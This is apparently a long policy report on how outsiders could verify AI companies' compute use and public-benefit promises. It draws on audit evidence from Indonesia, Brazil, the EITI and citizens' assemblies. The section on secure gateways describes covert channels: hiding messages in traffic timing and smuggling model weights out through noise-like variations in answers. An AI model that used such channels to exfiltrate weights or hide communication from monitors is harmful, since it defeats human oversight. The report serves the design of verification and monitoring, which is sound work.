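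Taxing AI profits would not entirely avoid the problem, as California's reliance on tax from AI shares shows. A fund could reduce it by investing across the economy, as Norway's does, though technology has grown to almost a quarter of the total there. Under Sanders's bill, the fund's assets and income would pay for the commission. Congress could instead give the job of examining AI companies to a body whose budget doesn't depend on their share prices, and require it to publish its findings whether or not the fund acts on them.

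## Can outsiders verify who holds computing power and how it is used?

A public body that examines AI companies needs to find out independently how many chips each company controls and what those chips are doing. Inspectors could learn much of this with existing tools if they had a right to enter data centres. Finding hidden sites is much harder, and even a perfect record of what every chip did would not show whether the public gained.

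### Why compute leaves a trail

Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. With these companies' cooperation, governments could count nearly every new AI chip before it reached a buyer.

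The chips then go into large data centres. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. A site with a tenth of that computing power has cooling much like a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

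Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

That gap could defeat a treaty against dangerous AI training, but it matters less for judging whether a large company is honest about its computing power. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would add only about 0.6% to the computing power Epoch estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

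### From a register to a re-run

An inspector checking the company that promised a tenth of its compute to medical research would start with a register of chips. Chip makers would report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report where they installed it. Cloud companies would also report large rentals, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. No public register of this kind exists. A European Union rule from 2024 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, but not which chips they hold or who rents them.

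Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments gave them access. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. For example, a chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of it, because the signals to and from the chip can't travel faster than light. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

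Counting chips doesn't show how they are used, so the company would also keep a log of its computing jobs. The inspector would pick some at random and repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results matched the log, she could subtract those jobs' chip-hours from the total available, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 could run the whole cluster for only 20 hours.

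Repeating a job exactly is hard because AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The log therefore has to record details such as software versions and which requests the chips processed together. It is also hard for rival states to set up a data centre that both trust.

### Checking 300 racks out of 10,000

Inspectors can check a random sample of jobs or racks instead of all of them. Suppose a company declares 10,000 racks of chips and has misreported 1% of them. A randomly chosen rack has a 99% chance of being correctly reported, so the chance that 300 random racks are all correctly reported is roughly 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. An inspector who checks 300 therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported rack. The same number of checks would work nearly as well for a million racks if 1% were misreported.

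Rarer cheating takes many more checks to detect. If only 10 of the 10,000 racks were misreported, 300 checks would find at least one about 26% of the time, and the inspector would need about 2,600 checks for a 95% chance. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every misreported rack she checks. If she misses half of them, a 95% chance of detection falls to about 78%.

Inspecting a sample of a company's computing racks works only if the company can't predict which racks the inspector will choose and its list includes every rack. If the company has another 2,000 racks in an undeclared warehouse, she can't find them by sampling the declared ones. To look for hidden racks like these, she needs satellite images, electricity records, chip sales records and whistleblowers.

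### A gateway that both sides can inspect

A company could falsify its log after hearing which jobs the inspector had chosen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this with a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, which would compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and it is not practical to recover the data from it. The company would store the traffic, and the inspector would receive only the hashes. If she challenged a hash, the company would have to send the corresponding data to a secure facility, where altered data would fail to match the hash.

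Neither the company nor the inspector has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The company could hide messages in unused parts of its traffic or in the timing of its signals, so the gateway overwrites those parts and sends data on a fixed schedule. The inspector could use the device to steal secrets, so optical splitters give the company a copy of everything the inspector receives. Both sides contribute to the random numbers the gateway uses, so neither can control them.

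The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers, where a company could hide information in small variations that look like ordinary computing noise. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. The gateway also can't stop secret work inside the building, and it relies on guards or sensors to ensure data has no other way out, such as a hidden radio link. Nobody has built the full device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

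### Chips that vouch for themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. That processor could certify that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. Opening the case would erase the secret keys that make the certificates credible.

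Some current chips have a weaker version called confidential computing, which can prove which software is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, cautions that this requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and gives limited protection against physical attacks on the hardware. A company has physical access to its own chips for years. Petrie and colleagues want open designs and a monitored supply chain so that rival states can check the hardware, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

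### Which model wrote the answer?

Outsiders can already use cryptography to check one narrow claim, that a particular AI model produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with university researchers and the company StarkWare. A provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and can then attach a proof to each answer. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

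The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Producing proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times the chip time that a standard system needs to process the same text. But Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, and FlashProve needs about nine seconds at its measured speed.

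Sampling could make proofs practical here too. If a provider had to prove one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after it had replied, the proofs would add only about 7% to 10% to its chip time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses sampling, which makes verification faster but less certain.

FlashProve isn't ready for ordinary chatbots. It handles only short texts and one type of model, and it uses whole-number arithmetic, which commercial systems usually don't. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers fully matched what the whole-number version would have chosen. A provider would have to serve that version to customers or accept looser checks. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that its paper, formal proofs and working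 code agree, and it hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

Inspectors who can run the model themselves can use another method, described by MATS, a training programme for AI researchers. It needs only two tokens of output to detect almost perfectly whether a provider has substituted a compressed version. Either method could help an embedded evaluator confirm that the public gets the model she tested. Neither would show how the company trained that model or how it uses its other chips.

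| Method | What it can prove | What each side must trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Who bought a chip and where it should be | Inspector: reports from makers and owners. Owner: the register's security | No public register of AI chips |
| Inspection | How many declared chips are at a site | Inspector: that she sees the whole site. Owner: that she keeps its secrets | Possible now, with legal access |
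| Secure gateway | That stored traffic matches what passed through | Inspector: that the site has no other exit. Owner: its own check that only hashes leave | Designed, not built |
| Re-running samples | That a declared job gives the recorded result | Both: the data centre that repeats it | Prototypes for AI answers; harder for training |
| Hardware guarantee | Location, amount of computation and other agreed facts | Both: the chip's design, factory and sealed case | Weaker versions in some chips |
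| Proof of inference | That a particular model gave an answer | Both: the cryptography and software. User: that the fingerprint is the right one | Open-source prototype |

### Anthropic's six-week delay

These methods would help check a recent claim by Anthropic. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next advanced model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed one and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

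METR's team inside Anthropic may be able to check the start date from internal records. An inspector with a gateway and a verified log of jobs could establish the date without relying on Anthropic's staff. But the inspector would need old emails, budgets and rental contracts to check whether Anthropic had really planned to begin in November, because no device could show that.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. A log could show that the model ran on the fifth day, but somebody would still have to decide whether the experiment was about safety or capability.

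### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with a similar task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors count and measure it, seal containers, and install cameras.

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors who regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad, reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations resolution gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not visited. Those inspectors had been working from an incomplete list, and an inspector who samples only declared computer racks could miss undeclared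 ones in the same way.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must report on related activities such as uranium mining and equipment manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. Most countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

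The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't punish anyone. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency also depends on governments for money, and the United States has traditionally provided about a quarter of its regular budget. The treaty doesn't require inspections in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. An agency that inspected computing power under the same exemption would miss most of the companies worth checking.

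Chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material in some ways. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up months later, but a finished computation may leave no physical trace. An operator can switch a chip from cancer research to cyberattacks in seconds by loading different software. As training methods improve, the same dangerous result requires fewer chips, whereas the amount of plutonium the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb has long stayed at eight kilograms. GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості* reports Anthropic's view that AI training is easier to hide than nuclear facilities.

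AI chips are in some ways easier for an inspector to track than nuclear material. Advanced chips come from a few factories, unlike uranium, which is mined in many countries. They also become outdated within several years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades. A register that began with new chips could therefore cover most of the compute that matters fairly soon, even if it never found all the old ones.

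### What the logs leave out

If all of this worked and inspectors confirmed that the medical company ran the promised jobs on a tenth of its chips, they would have verified most of its claim about how it uses its compute, but they still wouldn't know whether patients benefited.

Inspectors could struggle to decide which computing counts as medical. An inspector can rerun a job that simulates proteins and see what it does. But if a company trained a general-purpose model that both hospitals and advertisers use, the inspector could not tell from any log what share of the training was for medicine. The company and the public would need to agree on a rule for dividing it before the inspection.

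A register also does not fully establish who holds computing power. It could list Amazon as the owner of a chip and Anthropic as its user, but it would not show who controls either company.

### Who could switch off the chips?

A system that monitors every large data centre would itself be a form of concentrated power. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four include switches that could disable chips remotely, and two include monitoring where AI researchers work. Such measures might help stop a catastrophe, but a government could also use them against a company or a critic it disliked. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could stop buying the company's products and press contractors to drop them. If the government had controlled a remote switch, it could also have threatened to shut the company down.

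Hardware guarantees raise this problem even without an explicit off switch. In Petrie and colleagues' design, a chip could stop working unless it received an approved update, perhaps every three months. Whoever approved the updates could then disable the world's AI chips by withholding approval. The design allows anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states to hold this power. If five of seven governments had to approve each update, no single government could impose one, but any three could block an urgent security fix. Petrie and colleagues also consider a list of uses that later rules could never prohibit, which would protect hospitals better than a promise of restraint.

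Inspection also creates a surveillance risk, because an inspector might learn what customers ask their chatbots. Sending the inspector only hashes greatly reduces that risk. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes some AI requests from iPhones, already lets outsiders check what software its servers run without reading users' data. Power meters can reveal even less, since they give only a rough picture of a data centre's activity.

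But the secure gateway would create a new privacy risk, because the company would have to keep the traffic behind the hashes for as long as the agreement required. That archive could include millions of private conversations that police and hackers would want to read. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing their samples within days and letting the company delete the rest, but then they couldn't investigate the deleted traffic if a whistleblower came forward a year later.

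Privacy technology also doesn't determine who writes the rules. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes a US programme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to certain AI models. A security agency selects the models through a classified process, and officials showed the detailed framework to a handful of companies without publishing it. Stanger calls this centralisation "in near-pure form", because the public can't read the rules or appeal. She would prefer many locally governed AI systems, based in institutions such as libraries. Those would give people alternatives to the large companies, but someone would still need to inspect those companies' data centres.

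To check most claims about public benefit, inspectors need only the power to inspect and report. A legislature could let them count chips, sample logs and publish totals, and leave any order to shut down a data centre to a court that hears both sides. This process would be fast enough to establish whether a company had kept its promise to hospitals. It would be too slow to stop an AI system that was already out of control, which is the best argument for an emergency switch, but a government that wanted one would have to justify it separately.

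## Can the public do the checking itself?

Some reformers want the people affected to check power holders themselves instead of leaving it to professional inspectors, because these people lose out when a power holder cheats and there are too many of them to bribe. The best evidence comes from village roads in Indonesia and town governments in Brazil, where the public was most effective when auditors had already established the facts or when people were protecting their own pay.

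### 608 village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment in 608 villages on Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with public money, and a typical project cost about $8,900. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug sample holes to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken had built four short test roads to see how much material normally goes missing during construction. He then compared the cost implied by the materials, prices and wages with what each village said it had spent. On average, about 24% of the money was unaccounted for.

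In some villages, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely check their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. The auditors would also read out their findings at an open village meeting. In other villages, the researchers sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explain how they spent the money. Villagers think it rude to attend uninvited, so without these invitations a village head could fill the room with his supporters. A third group of villages got the invitations along with an anonymous comment form, and a researcher read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

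| What changed | Effect on the share of money missing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A certain audit | Down 9 percentage points | Fairly strong |
| Invitations | Down 3 points | Could be chance |
| Invitations and comment forms, handed out by neighbourhood heads | Up 1 point | Could be chance |
| Invitations and comment forms, sent home through schools | Down 6 to 8 points | Borderline |

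The audits also paid for themselves. Each cost about $335 and reduced the missing money by about $468.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40% and cut missing spending on wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing spending on materials, a much larger part of the budget, hardly changed. Olken's explanation is that a labourer who complains about stolen wages may get them back, whereas a villager who complains about thin gravel shares any benefit with some 2,500 other adults. Lack of information seems a less likely reason, because villagers' suspicions matched the missing money for materials better than the missing wages. Alaskans similarly watch their yearly dividend closely because it is paid to each of them.

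The comment forms seem to have helped only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the forms came back with better marks even though more money was missing in those villages, so the heads apparently gave them to people who already liked the project. A company that surveys its own users could also get a flattering result by choosing whom to ask.

The audits had limits too. About 20% of the money still went missing in audited villages. Auditors found faults in 90% of those villages, but these were mostly paperwork errors, which were rarely enough to prosecute anyone. Officials who expected an audit also gave more jobs to relatives, which the auditors did not check. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates only about 6% of the money went missing in those villages, which suggests that officials feared what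 voters would do with the findings.

### A lottery in Brazil

Ferraz and Finan tested that idea in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. It published summaries of the findings online and sent them to the media. Ferraz and Finan studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004. The lottery picked 205 of them for an audit before the election and 168 for one afterwards, so people in the second group voted without seeing audit results.

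On average, an audit before the election made little difference to a mayor's chances of re-election, but voters treated clean and corrupt mayors differently. Where auditors reported two corrupt acts, publication cut the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or about a sixth of the usual rate. With three, the drop was almost 14 points. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were worse than they expected.

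Local radio made voters respond more strongly to both good and bad audit reports. In a municipality with one station, a report of two corrupt acts reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17, which gave honest mayors good reason to welcome audits.

These results are less certain than the use of a lottery suggests. The 7-point estimate leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five corrupt acts, and when they are included, the effect is smaller and could be due to chance. The lottery also didn't decide which towns had radio stations. Ferraz and Finan found that differences in education, population or political competition didn't explain the radio result, but other differences between towns with and without stations might.

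Evidence from later audits suggests that prosecutors matter more than voters. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2016), Avis, Ferraz and Finan found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. An earlier audit also made legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, about 20% more likely. Using a model, they attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. News still helped. In places with local media, corruption also fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality that had been audited. The same audits had less effect on unelected officials. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found only one short-run improvement among these officials, in management practices, and only in very corrupt municipalities.

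### When information changes nothing

Giving people facts is often not enough to make them act. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled six randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Within two months of an election, researchers gave voters accurate information about their politicians by leaflet, text message or video. Across 24,007 observations, good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.4, but neither figure was statistically different from zero. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance and promised to report whatever they found, so they could not quietly drop a disappointing result.

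This doesn't flatly contradict the earlier Brazilian study. The pooled trials could reliably detect only a shift of about 5 voters in every 100 or more, and a smaller shift can unseat a mayor in a close race. The trials also delivered the information privately. A radio report reaches a whole town at once, so listeners know their neighbours have heard it too, and rival candidates can campaign on it. This difference in delivery may explain the different results, though the trials did not test it.

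The lesson for checking AI companies is that experts should establish the facts and someone should then broadcast them to people who can act. A table of chip-hours on a government website would probably have little effect. People would be much more likely to act on a report that a named company had given local hospitals a third of what it promised, if it were published while the state was deciding whether to renew the company's cheap electricity.

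### Counting what miners pay

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), launched in 2003, tries to build both expert checking and public scrutiny into one system. More than 50 countries with oil, gas or minerals take part, and it works in several steps:

1. Companies disclose what they paid to government agencies, and the agencies disclose what they received.
2. An independent party compares the two sets of figures. If a mine reports paying $100 million and the treasury reports receiving $92 million, somebody has to explain the other $8 million.
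3. A national group with seats for government, industry and civil society oversees the work. In Britain, as UK EITI (2024) explains, its members also include the governments of all four nations.
4. From time to time, the country goes through Validation. The national group gathers evidence that the country has met the initiative's requirements, and assessors score each one. EITI (2023) reserves the full 100 points for countries that also do what the standard merely encourages.
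5. The country can comment on the assessment before the initiative's international board makes the final decision and sets a deadline for improvements.

Comparing payments with receipts can reveal money that disappears on the way to the treasury, but it can't show whether the country got a fair price. If a government sells its gas for half its value, the two sets of figures will still match. The standard now also covers contracts, licences and the real owners of companies, which makes a bad deal easier to spot.

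### Did disclosure make anyone richer?

The evidence that the EITI reduces corruption is mixed. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues reported in 2016 that the first 16 countries to comply with its rules mostly did no better on measures of governance and growth than they had before joining, or than other countries. In 2017, Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues found that corruption tends to get worse over time in mineral-rich countries, but that membership seemed to offer some protection.

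Countries choose whether to join, so neither study can separate the effect of membership from the effect of having a government willing to join. A newer study, BMZ (2026), published by Germany's development ministry, combines governance and investment indicators with interviews in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Interviews can help explain why disclosure was useful in one country and not in another, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

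There is even less evidence on living standards. EITI's *Driving impact* suggests that more time may be needed to judge the effect on poverty, although the programme is more than twenty years old. It also cites a review of 50 evaluations, which concluded that the initiative has succeeded in spreading the norm of transparency. That is a real achievement, but it does not show that services such as clinics have improved. The introduction to *Critical Reflections on 15 Years of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* accepts that transparency is not enough to solve the problems of resource-rich countries.

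### Who sits in the public's seats?

A government can weaken the national group by controlling who fills its civil-society seats, or by frightening the people who hold them. Azerbaijan was once a model member. In 2014 its government froze the bank accounts of many independent organisations, including some that worked on the EITI, and tightened the rules on foreign grants. The seats still existed, but critics of the government could hardly use them. The board suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017, and the government left the initiative the next day. In Equatorial Guinea, which lost its candidate status in 2010, campaigners complained that the country had almost no groups independent of the government to take part.

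Such problems continue. *Five years of collective impact* (2024), a report by the campaign coalition Publish What You Pay, says that members have faced retaliation and threats for well-founded advocacy. Mines Actu reports that EITI's board told Burkina Faso to correct 14 shortcomings, including how it involved civil society and how it ran its national group. EITI says it was also monitoring limits on civil society in Niger, Peru, Tajikistan and the United Kingdom in 2025.

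The scoring system reflects some of this but can also obscure it. Mediatracnet reports that Nigeria scored 92 for outcomes and impact, 71.5 for transparency and only 52.5 for stakeholder engagement. The average is 72, which the board called moderate. If the group that oversees the figures isn't free to object, there is also less reason to trust the other two scores.

The board can suspend a country but can't make it stay, which is a weakness when the country has most to hide. Outsiders did at least learn something from Azerbaijan's departure.

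### Choosing citizens by lot

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members at random instead of reserving seats, usually through two lotteries. The first picks households to invite, and the second picks members from the volunteers so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organisers posted 30,000 invitations, about 1,700 people volunteered, and the second lottery chose 110. Members then hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

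An assembly of 100 people chosen at random would represent majority opinion quite well. If 60% of the country held some view, its supporters would fail to win a majority of seats only about 3% of the time. But most people who are invited don't respond. If opponents of that view were twice as likely to volunteer, supporters would make up only 43% of the volunteers. Matching members to the population by age and region would not necessarily correct this. Organisers can also match members by their opinion on the subject, as Climate Assembly UK did by asking volunteers how worried they were about climate change.

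Assemblies are hard to lobby in advance because nobody knows who the members will be. A company would have to persuade the whole country beforehand or win over about fifty members during a few weekends. Members don't need campaign money, and most will never look for a job in the industry. Lobbyists could still approach them once their names are known, so organisers may do better to keep the names private until the final vote.

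The lottery itself needs checking. In 2018 the organisers of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly removed seven replacement members after learning that a recruiter had found them through acquaintances.

### How to steer an assembly

An organiser can influence an assembly much more easily than a lobbyist can, because the organiser normally writes the question. Parliamentary committees asked Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so members were not deciding whether it should get there much sooner, as some protesters demanded. An AI company could similarly ask citizens how polite its chatbot should be without asking who should get the profits.

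Organisers also choose the experts. Members who have only a few weekends to learn a subject depend on whoever selects the speakers and writes the briefing papers. A panel of advisers who disagree with one another can help, and so can letting members call their own witnesses.

Funding can raise doubts about a citizens' assembly even when the funder doesn't interfere. About three quarters of Climate Assembly UK's £520,000 budget came from two charitable foundations, one of which exists to promote action on climate change. Nothing suggests that this foundation dictated the results, but its funding gave sceptics an easy reason to dismiss them. If Anthropic or OpenAI paid for an assembly about its own power, the suspicion would be much greater. A levy on the whole industry, spent by someone outside it, would be a better source of money.

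Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens in the German-speaking region of Belgium has chosen the subjects for citizens' assemblies, instead of leaving that choice to politicians. Parliament must give reasons if it rejects an assembly's recommendation.

Governments can also ignore a citizens' assembly's recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and his government weakened or dropped many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's response about 3 out of 10 on average. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect. Its recommendation led to a 2018 referendum that gave voters the final say, and about 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban.

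### AI companies ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them online. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution". About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own list of principles. They trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's list. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

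The researchers had considerable influence over the result. They screened for people who already knew something about AI, removed irrelevant statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest for use in training. Those steps were probably necessary, but a different team could have produced a somewhat different constitution from the same votes.

Anthropic did not release the publicly guided model as a product. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude, written mainly by its own staff.

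In May 2023, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in collecting democratic input on how AI should behave. Almost 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. In January 2024 it set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules based on the suggestions it chose to accept.

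Taiwan's government has come closer to giving such input real force. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to an online assembly, where about 450 of those invited discussed how to deal with deceptive content. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that put new duties on platforms carrying advertisements. Officials present the law as a result of the assembly, though online fraud was already a major political issue and parliament might well have acted anyway.

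No leading AI company appears to have promised to follow the public's answer whatever it is. The 2023 experiments were also mostly about what a chatbot should say. Someone could agree with every rule in the public constitution and still object to how much computing power Anthropic controls.

### Which jobs suit the public?

The public is best placed to set the standard. An assembly could decide whether people abroad count as part of "the public", or how much of a general-purpose model's training a company may count as medical research. These are value judgments that members could make without seeing any secret code. A legislature would still have to make the standard binding, and it should do so before the company knows how it is likely to score.

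Choosing the validator is harder for an assembly. Members can recognise an obvious conflict of interest, such as an auditor with a pending job offer from the company. They are less able to judge an auditor's methods, so they would rely on whoever drew up the shortlist. Letting several bodies nominate candidates, including some that distrust the industry, would reduce that problem. Members could then question the candidates in public.

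A smaller panel could also judge some disputes, much as a jury does. Suppose the company that promised a tenth of its compute to medical research counts a job towards that total, but a hospital says the job was mainly product development. Ordinary people can listen to both sides and decide which account fits the agreed standard. If the evidence includes trade secrets or dangerous details, a dozen people bound by confidentiality could see it more safely than a hundred. The panel should not decide whether a cryptographic proof is valid, because that requires understanding the mathematics as well as being sensible and impartial.

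Most technical checking should therefore stay with professionals. The main exception is checking whether people received what the company promised. A hospital knows how many chip-hours it got and whether they came when its researchers could use them, and a patient knows what she paid for a treatment. Like the Javanese labourers, they have a personal reason to complain. A validator could survey a random sample of these hospitals and patients every year and compare their answers with the company's records, as Gujarat's re-checks did with auditors' readings. The validator would need to choose the sample and collect the answers directly, because a company that sent out the forms could behave like the neighbourhood heads.
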